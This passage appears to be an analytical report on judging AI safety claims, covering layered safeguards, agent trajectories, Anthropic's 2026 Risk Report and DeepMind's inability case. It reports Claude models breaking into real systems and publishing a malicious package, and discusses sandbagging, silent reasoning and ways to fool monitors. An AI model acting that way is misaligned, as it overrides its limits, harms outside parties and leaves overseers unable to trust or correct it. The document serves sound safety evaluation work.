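
In this test, the rules work much better alongside a judge. However, Yang doesn't conclude that the rules and the judge fail independently, because a planned statistical test did not establish this and no attacker adapted to the safeguards. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in an area they weren't written for, mainly cloud services. At that rate, even if the rules failed independently of the judge, they would stop only about half of the dangerous actions that the judge missed.

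A safeguard's own miss rate also doesn't reliably show how much it adds to other safeguards. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer missed 20% fewer actions, but stacks that combined the rules with three judges missed exactly the same actions as before.

The number of misses also depends on how a miss is defined. One judge often referred actions to a human reviewer. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. The higher figure is the relevant one for a company with no reviewer.

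### Attacking the safeguards together

Even a joint count on a fixed set of cases can understate the risk, because an attacker can look for inputs that get past the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore compare three measurements. In the first, testers attack each safeguard separately and see which harmful requests get past both, though perhaps in different wordings. In the second, they run the safeguards on identical inputs. In the third, they attack the whole system, which is closest to what a real attacker does.

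The researchers tested safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a weakly protected model from 2023. With six safeguards installed together, attacks succeeded on 57% of harmful requests. When each safeguard was tested alone, attacks got past every one of the six on 47% of the requests, which predicted a 47% success rate for the combination. The best single safeguard allowed 65%, so adding the other five lowered the rate by 8 percentage points instead of the predicted 18.

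Adding a seventh safeguard, a language model trained to recognise harmful text, reduced the joint failure rate to 2%. That model alone let through only 3% of requests, so it provided nearly all the protection. A different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget got 19% of requests past it. A joint failure rate therefore needs to be reported with the attack used as well as the safeguards.

Combining safeguards can also block more harmless requests than expected. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of a set of harmless requests were refused by at least one of them. When combined, they refused 83%. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or instructions, so combining them can produce refusals that none produces alone.

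It is harder to say why safeguards fail together. Some requests are easier to get answered than others. Two runs of the same attack against the unprotected model succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that. Yang attributed between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficult cases, depending on the method. The company can use a measured joint failure rate without knowing the cause, but knowing it would help when choosing a safeguard to add.

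### When earlier actions change later ones

A sequence of actions by an agent can also be harmful even when each action is harmless by itself. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document containing passwords and then sends an email. Each action is safe by itself, but together they can leak the passwords. To detect this, a tester has to examine the trajectory, the full sequence of actions and their results.

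In long conversations, or when a model has memory, multiplying the chances of success at each step is valid only if each chance takes account of what has already happened. Tests that start every step with a clean history don't measure those chances.

Suppose the chemistry company's purchasing agent has a 0.01% chance of a serious failure at each step when its history is clean. Over 100 steps, its total risk would be about 1%. But if it also has a 1% chance at each step of saving a wrong fact to memory, after which every later step has a 5% chance of serious failure, the total risk rises to about 55%. A test of single steps with clean histories would measure the 0.01% correctly but miss nearly all of this risk.

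Safeguards designed for single answers don't necessarily work on trajectories. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested monitors on six collections of agent trajectories and scored them out of 100, penalizing both misses and false alarms. The best openly available monitor scored 62.3. Their own method, which reads a model's internal activity, scored 86.2, but only 65.7 on collections it hadn't seen in training. The higher score is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on a new kind of task.

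### What a claim about a trajectory must specify

A trajectory-level claim should begin with the starting conditions: the task, the tools and permissions, and anything already in memory. It should also specify who can add text along the way and how long the agent may run. If the agent keeps its memory from one order to the next, the trajectory continues across those orders.

The claim then has to define a failure. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) notes that a model can write a refusal and still carry out the forbidden action, so testers should check what the agent did as well as what it wrote. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) gives a clear rule that a trajectory is unsafe if the agent carried out at least one violating action, not counting any that a safeguard blocked. This rule catches the leaked passwords only if whoever judges the email also considers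 what the agent read earlier.

That paper excludes a trajectory from the count if the judge can't decide about it and no violation has been found. For example, if 5 of 100 trajectories are found unsafe and the judge can't decide about 20 others, the reported rate is 5/80, or 6.25%, but the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 25%. A cautious developer should report the upper bound too.

If a safety claim relies on somebody stopping the agent, it must also specify when. In each of 1,139 trajectories, *PASTABench* (2026) marks the first visible warning and the point after which continuing would lead to irreversible harm. A monitor that detects the harm only after the second point may help an investigation, but it can't support a claim of prevention.

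Proofs can also cover trajectories. Koomullil chains the proofs for separate actions into a certificate for the whole sequence, using conditions that must hold before and after each action. As with his proofs about single actions, the agent could satisfy every stated condition and still leak the passwords if no condition covered them.

A usable claim about the purchasing agent might be: "If each session starts with an empty memory and the current tools, the agent will send confidential data outside the company or buy ingredients that together make the gas in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions of up to 200 actions." To support this, the company needs about 3,000 independent test sessions with no failures. Each session counts as one trial, even though the full test could contain 600,000 actions.

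### Repairing each argument

To assess harm spread over several answers, the company needs to evaluate more than individual answers. It could ask testers to find a harmless stand-in for the recipe, let them use several accounts and other public models, and compare their success with that of similar people who don't have the assistant. If it can't run such a test, it should narrow its claim to "the assistant won't write out the recipe in one answer" and not promise that the assistant can't help someone find it.

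For layered safeguards, a company should measure how often they fail together on the same cases, and then attack the assembled system. If it knows only the separate miss rates of two filters, it can still claim that their combined miss rate is no higher than the lower of the two, because any case that both filters miss is also missed by the better one. This holds only if both rates come from the same distribution of cases and neither filter changes the other's inputs.

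For agents, the company can test whole sessions, or change the system so that a narrower claim is enough. For example, it could clear the agent's memory after each order, limit the number of actions, and require a person to approve anything irreversible. Errors in one order could then no longer affect the next through memory, and the company could add up the risks of separate orders with much more confidence.

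## Checking two published safety cases for changes of unit

A developer can collect sound evidence about inputs, safeguards and earlier models and still reach a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. In a safety case of nearly 200 pages, the faulty step may be a single sentence, which is easy to miss when the surrounding evidence is good.

### A procedure for reading a safety case

A reviewer can look for such steps by writing down five things:

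1. the unit of the conclusion: an input, a stated distribution of inputs, or the whole model or system
2. the unit of each piece of evidence
3. every step where they differ, including steps from one distribution to another or from an old model to a new one
4. the linking assumption that each of those steps needs
5. what anyone did to test that assumption

Suppose the chemistry company writes, "The assistant refused all 520 requests for the recipe, so we can publish its weights." The company is using evidence about a distribution of typed requests to support a conclusion about what the model can do after anyone retrains it. This argument assumes that a model able to supply the recipe would have done so when asked. The company did not test this assumption, which is probably false because fine-tuning can remove refusals.

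In a published safety case, the fifth item usually takes the most work. Developers rarely leave an assumption unsupported, but the support may be an expert's judgement, an experiment on a different model, or another claim in the same document. If several steps depend on the same claim, a mistake in that claim could undermine all of them.

If a safety case relies on an untested assumption, the reader needs some other reason to believe its conclusion. The assumption may still be true, and finding it doesn't show that the system is dangerous.

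### What Anthropic adds up

Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report on 14 August, covering its models as of 15 July. The part on misalignment in high-stakes settings assesses the risk that a model with extensive access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research, and so make a later catastrophe more likely. The analysis focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. Anthropic rates the risk as "low", up from "very low" in February.

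In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation" that a model performs in a given context, and it doesn't classify whole models as aligned or misaligned. A computation is misaligned if it influences the output, or plausibly could, and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's constitution for its models. A misaligned computation can produce output that looks harmless.

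Total risk is then the expected catastrophic harm from all the misaligned computations of the covered models, minus the harm that safeguards prevent. This resembles summing q(x) over a deployment, with each failure weighted by the harm it does. The conclusion is therefore about the distribution of inputs these models will actually process, so a bad disposition that none of those inputs triggers adds nothing to the total.

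Anthropic divides the risk into three parts:

- **Known misalignment** is a kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists.
- **Unknown severe pervasive misalignment** would occur across a broad range of inputs, so Anthropic would expect to see it in training or testing.
- **Unknown severe context-dependent misalignment** would occur in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss.

"Severe" means that the misalignment could contribute to one of eight listed pathways to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or planting code to help a future misaligned model. Each part of the risk is a product of three factors:

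risk = P(it occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated.

The third factor is a share of harm, which can be very different from a share of incidents. Suppose a model takes ten misaligned actions. Nine would each do 1 unit of harm and the tenth would do 1,000. A monitor that stops only the nine small ones stops 90% of the actions but leaves about 99% of the harm. A miss rate measured on everyday misbehaviour therefore can't be used as an estimate of this factor.

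thezvi accepts the sum as an accounting identity but doesn't see how anyone could calculate it or use it. Anthropic doesn't try to put a number on each computation. It argues for each factor in words such as "unlikely" and "low".

### The eight claims

| Claim | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | A reason to expect warning signs if something is wrong |
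| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The size of the harm from known misalignment |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | The probability of pervasive misalignment |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | The size of the context-dependent part before mitigation |
| 5. Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | The third factor for those two parts |
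| 6. Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | The third factor for the pervasive part |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | A reason to consider only the eight pathways |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | A reason to consider only misalignment that arises by itself |

Known misalignment certainly occurs, so Anthropic has to argue that it does little harm and that safeguards stop most of what it could do. For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic relies much more on the argument that it is unlikely. thezvi objects even to the modest Claim 6, because if pervasive misalignment exists and is still unknown, Anthropic's methods for finding it have already failed, and mitigation that depends on those methods would probably fail too.

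Whether misalignment is pervasive or context-dependent depends on the distribution of inputs. thezvi points out that the trigger could be the model's confidence that nobody is training or testing it. A model with that trigger might misbehave in much of its real work but never in a test, so context-dependent misalignment could still be very common in use.

Claim 7 changes the distribution from the pathways Anthropic listed to every way a model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's sub-claims explain why each listed pathway is unlikely to succeed. But as thezvi argues, good defences against the eight pathways Anthropic planned for are weak evidence about pathways it didn't foresee. The defences would be better evidence if someone else had chosen the eight pathways and Anthropic had built its defences without knowing what they were.

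The sum also leaves out harm from honest mistakes and incompetence, because Anthropic's definition doesn't count the computations behind them as misaligned. thezvi relays an example from the researcher Nate Soares, in which a model carelessly creates subagents that then behave badly. An estimate of whether Mythos 5 will contribute to a catastrophe by any route would have to add these risks separately.

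### How much rests on Claim 1

Covert capabilities are abilities that would let a model undermine oversight without being detected. Anthropic's evidence that its models lack them is that the models did badly on tests of abilities such as reasoning without writing it down, disguising actions, and misbehaving only on selected occasions.

Claim 1 is about what the models are able to do, but the evidence is about their performance on a set of test tasks, so Anthropic has to assume that the tests brought out the models' full ability. This assumption is least reliable when it matters most, because a model with strong covert capabilities might be able to hide them during the tests. thezvi makes this objection but thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, and finds some reassurance in evidence from translating internal activity into text.

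Other claims depend on Claim 1 because they rely on the absence of warning signs as evidence. If a misaligned model could hide its reasoning, an alignment assessment that found no problems would be weak evidence for Claim 3, as would monitors that raised no alarms for Claim 5. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that many of its other claims would then fail.

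As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose Claim 1 has a 5% chance of being false. If it is true, the alignment assessment and monitoring each independently miss 5% of dangerous models. If it is false, each misses 90%.

- Average miss rate of each safeguard: 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 90% = 9.25%
- Joint miss rate if someone multiplies the averages: 9.25% × 9.25% = 0.86%
- True joint miss rate: 0.95 × 0.25% + 0.05 × 81% = 4.3%

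The true figure is five times as high, and 94% of it comes from the unlikely case in which Claim 1 is false. Making the monitors better at reading written reasoning would therefore help much less than testing Claim 1 more thoroughly.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found the same dependence in practice. It reports that one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for weeks, acting in place of an AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort (METR, 2026). But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to beat the monitors.

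That conclusion is reasonable only if models have to write down any plan to attack the monitors. Mythos 5.2 has already improved at reasoning silently, so Anthropic needs to test this assumption again for each new model.

### From earlier models to new ones

Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. One is its experience with prior models. Anthropic also used such experience in its February report, before its reports covered Mythos 5 and Model 2.

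This step uses evidence about earlier models to support a conclusion about new ones. It requires that similar training produces similar dispositions and that Anthropic would have noticed severe pervasive misalignment in the earlier models. The second requirement depends on Claim 1.

Even with perfect detection, a clean record covers few models. Suppose Anthropic had trained ten models and none was severely misaligned. If they were independent draws from some population of models, the record would rule out only rates of severe misalignment above 26%, at 95% confidence. Successive Claude models share much of their training, which makes it more plausible to generalize from past models to the next one, but also means that ten of them provide less information than ten independent models would.

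The argument therefore depends on the other three reasons for much of its support. Anthropic has deliberately trained models to be misaligned, and it takes that experience as a sign that such misalignment is somewhat unlikely to arise by accident. It also thinks the new models' actual training is somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment, and it considers the misalignment unlikely given the results of its alignment assessment.

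None of these four sub-claims is as strong as "very unlikely", so Claim 3 depends on how well they combine. Four sub-claims that each cut the odds of misalignment to a third would together cut them 81-fold if they were independent, but only threefold if they all relied on the same observation. The true reduction is presumably somewhere in between, because the experiments with deliberate misalignment are separate evidence but much of the other evidence assumes that a badly misaligned model would show signs of it.

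Anthropic also concedes that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. thezvi suggests this could happen if a model can carry out a risky strategy long before it judges the strategy likely enough to work. Good behaviour up to that point would then be poor evidence about the next model. Model 2 is less worrying than most cases because Anthropic reports no jump in capability comparable to the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

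### Would anyone have noticed?

For most harm from the use of models inside the company, Claim 5 depends on four steps. A model trying to do serious harm would have to try repeatedly, some of those attempts would happen where monitors look, a monitor would flag at least one of them, and Anthropic would then stop the harm.

Let c be the chance that a monitor reads an attempt, and d the chance that it flags an attempt it reads. If k attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one is

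1 − (1 − c × d)^k.

One of Anthropic's monitors reads a 25% sample of cases where common coding agents might take an impactful action. If it flagged 40% of the harmful attempts it read, it would have a 10% chance of catching any single attempt and an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20.

Repetition helps much less if the attempts share a blind spot. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage. If it made every attempt in one of those gaps, c would be zero, and so would the chance of catching it, however many attempts it made. After the first alarm, a second stage of filtering removes about 184 of every 185 false alarms, but thezvi notes that in two cases it also discarded most of the true ones.

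The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 are a real test of whether Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to be simulated. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic is most concerned about the incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

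Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 old transcripts. It ran this scan only after trouble at OpenAI, as thezvi notes. The office of US Representative Casar asked in a letter whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no others. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This is good evidence that such cases are rare, but weaker evidence that there are no more. Finding all four known cases is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 47%, and these four were probably easier to find than unknown ones because Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

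#### What the incidents do to the claims

Anthropic's pre-release auditing had found no sign of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within its permitted scope. When Anthropic later built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Yet the first three incidents involved only six of the roughly 141,000 transcripts, or about 1 in 23,500. Those transcripts came from several models and many kinds of exercise, so their average rate was almost useless for predicting how Mythos 5 would behave in this particular exercise. Anthropic had conceded in the Risk Report that some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expected.

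The incidents also weaken the inference that harmful behavior will be caught if it is monitored. Anthropic tested new monitors that review the models' written reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal what it did. The monitor could therefore miss the incident without the model using any covert capability, so Anthropic might fail to notice it even if Claim 1 were entirely true. Interpretability evidence weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. If they were, the incident would also count slightly against Claim 1.

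Other safeguards did better in these retrospective tests. Anthropic's new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the hacking classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents from the first scan. But Anthropic had switched off the hacking safeguards for the original exercises. Similarly, its bioweapon classifiers hadn't covered the contractor traffic that The Next Web reported on.

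In a separate test, the UK's AISI deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36%. The rate applies to this hacking exercise without the usual safeguards and shouldn't be used for ordinary customers. The result does show that the earlier incidents weren't due only to one misconfigured environment.

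Anthropic itself made a change of unit when it first explained the incidents. In July it concluded from the models' written reasoning that they had believed their targets were part of the simulation. It later withdrew this conclusion, acknowledging that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about beliefs from the models' words alone. The better test was to rerun Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions didn't meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous.

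The incidents leave much of the Risk Report's argument intact. Anthropic found no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned tasks, so the incidents are only weak evidence of the pervasive misalignment that Claim 3 concerns. The harm was also far from catastrophic. The incidents are much stronger evidence against the assumption that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour early enough to stop it.

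Anthropic attributes its higher risk rating to increased uncertainty after these disclosures, though it said in the report that its arguments probably still supported "very low". thezvi disagrees, partly because Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment alone as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one part of it. Raising the rating was the right decision, but without a definition of "low" it is hard to judge whether Anthropic raised it enough.

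The evidence would better support a narrower conclusion, such as "Across a broad range of tasks, we have found no sign that Mythos 5 or Model 2 pursues harmful goals of its own. We would probably detect a model that pursued such goals if it had to plan in writing. We can't give a similar assurance for unusual situations we haven't tested or for activity our monitors don't cover."

### What METR's reviews could check

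METR reviewed several of Anthropic's 2026 reports, with very different levels of access. For a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted version and other non-public evidence. METR thought the report generally presented the evidence clearly but wanted more analysis in places.

METR's review of a different section of the February Risk Report, on automated research and development, shows why a reviewer should judge an argument separately from its conclusion. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the evidence in that section alone. Later evidence supported the rating, so a reader who checked only whether Anthropic was right would have missed that the published argument was too weak to show it.

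For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call the review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. With that access, reviewers can check whether the conclusions follow from the stated evidence, but they can't rerun the tests or look for results that Anthropic left out. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions during that process.

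METR had much more access when it reviewed the August section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is automation doubling the pace of AI progress. The risk of catastrophe and the speed of research are different things, so agreeing with Anthropic about the risk doesn't support its view that it hadn't reached the threshold.

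### Google DeepMind's argument from inability

Google DeepMind's researchers argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of successfully pursuing harmful goals, rather than that it was unlikely to pursue them. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025) defines scheming as knowingly and covertly pursuing an objective that conflicts with the developer's intentions. It treats two abilities as necessary for successful scheming. Stealth is a model's ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Situational awareness is its ability to reason about itself, its environment and its deployment, and to use that reasoning to reach a goal.

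The researchers built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. None of the frontier models they tested showed a concerning level of either ability. The researchers argue that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming in a real deployment.

| Step | From | To | Linking assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks to missing ability | Results on 16 tests | The model lacks the two abilities | The tests cover those abilities, and the model performed as well as it could |
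| Missing ability to no severe harm | The model lacks the two abilities | It can't cause severe harm by scheming | Severe harm requires those abilities wherever people deploy the model |

A model's failure on test tasks is good evidence that it lacks an ability if the tests are easier than the real task. For example, a model that can't deceive a simple simulated overseer probably can't deceive a careful human team. This reasoning resembles Clymer and colleagues' standard argument for inability, which also uses stand-in tasks.

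An external review of the case in April 2026 found weaknesses in both steps. One was that the case didn't define the boundary of the system. "Gemini 2.5 Pro" could mean the weights alone, or the weights with tools, memory and several copies working together, and these additions might give the system an ability that the model lacks by itself. Stealth also depends on the monitoring, so a model that can't get past Google's own monitors might get past those of a customer who checks the logs once a month.

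The reviewers also considered the test suites narrow. A model that failed all five stealth tests could still succeed in up to 45% of the ways to be stealthy, even if the five tests were a random sample of those ways. The researchers chose the tests because they expected them to be relevant, which may make them better than a random sample. But that expectation is another linking assumption that someone has to test.

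The case doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance either. Suppose a model without the two abilities always fails the tests, and a model that has them and tries its best fails 5% of the time. A failure then cuts the odds that the model has the abilities to a twentieth of what they were. But if 20% of capable models would fail on purpose, capable models fail 24% of the time overall (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100%). Starting from even odds, a model that fails then has a 19% chance of being capable, up from about 5%.

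Deliberately failing a stealth test without being noticed takes considerable stealth, but a defender of the argument can't rely on this, because the test is meant to establish whether the model has stealth. Training the model on correct answers, which exposed the sandbagging models in the UK auditing game, would provide separate evidence.

The reviewers' most serious objection is to the second step. They gave counter-examples to its premise that a model needs stealth to cause severe harm. An agent wouldn't need stealth if it acted too quickly for anyone to intervene, if the people watching it misunderstood what they saw, or if nobody read its logs.

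The Claude incidents make this objection much harder to dismiss. The models weren't scheming and the harm wasn't severe, as Phuong and colleagues define those terms. But the models broke into real systems without concealing it, yet one incident went undiscovered for about seven months. How much stealth a model needs depends on how closely people are watching, so testing the model alone can't establish that it has too little stealth.

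The case still has merits. It has few premises, and a critic can attack each one separately. It doesn't depend on knowing the model's goals, which are very hard to establish. It also makes clear that the argument would no longer apply to a later model that passed the tests. Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities would be easier to check if it came with a similar condition.

The evidence could support a version like this: "With the tools and prompts we used, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show enough stealth or situational awareness on these 16 tests to get past the kind of oversight we simulated. This holds if the model wasn't underperforming on purpose, and it doesn't cover deployments with weaker oversight or harm that doesn't require concealment."
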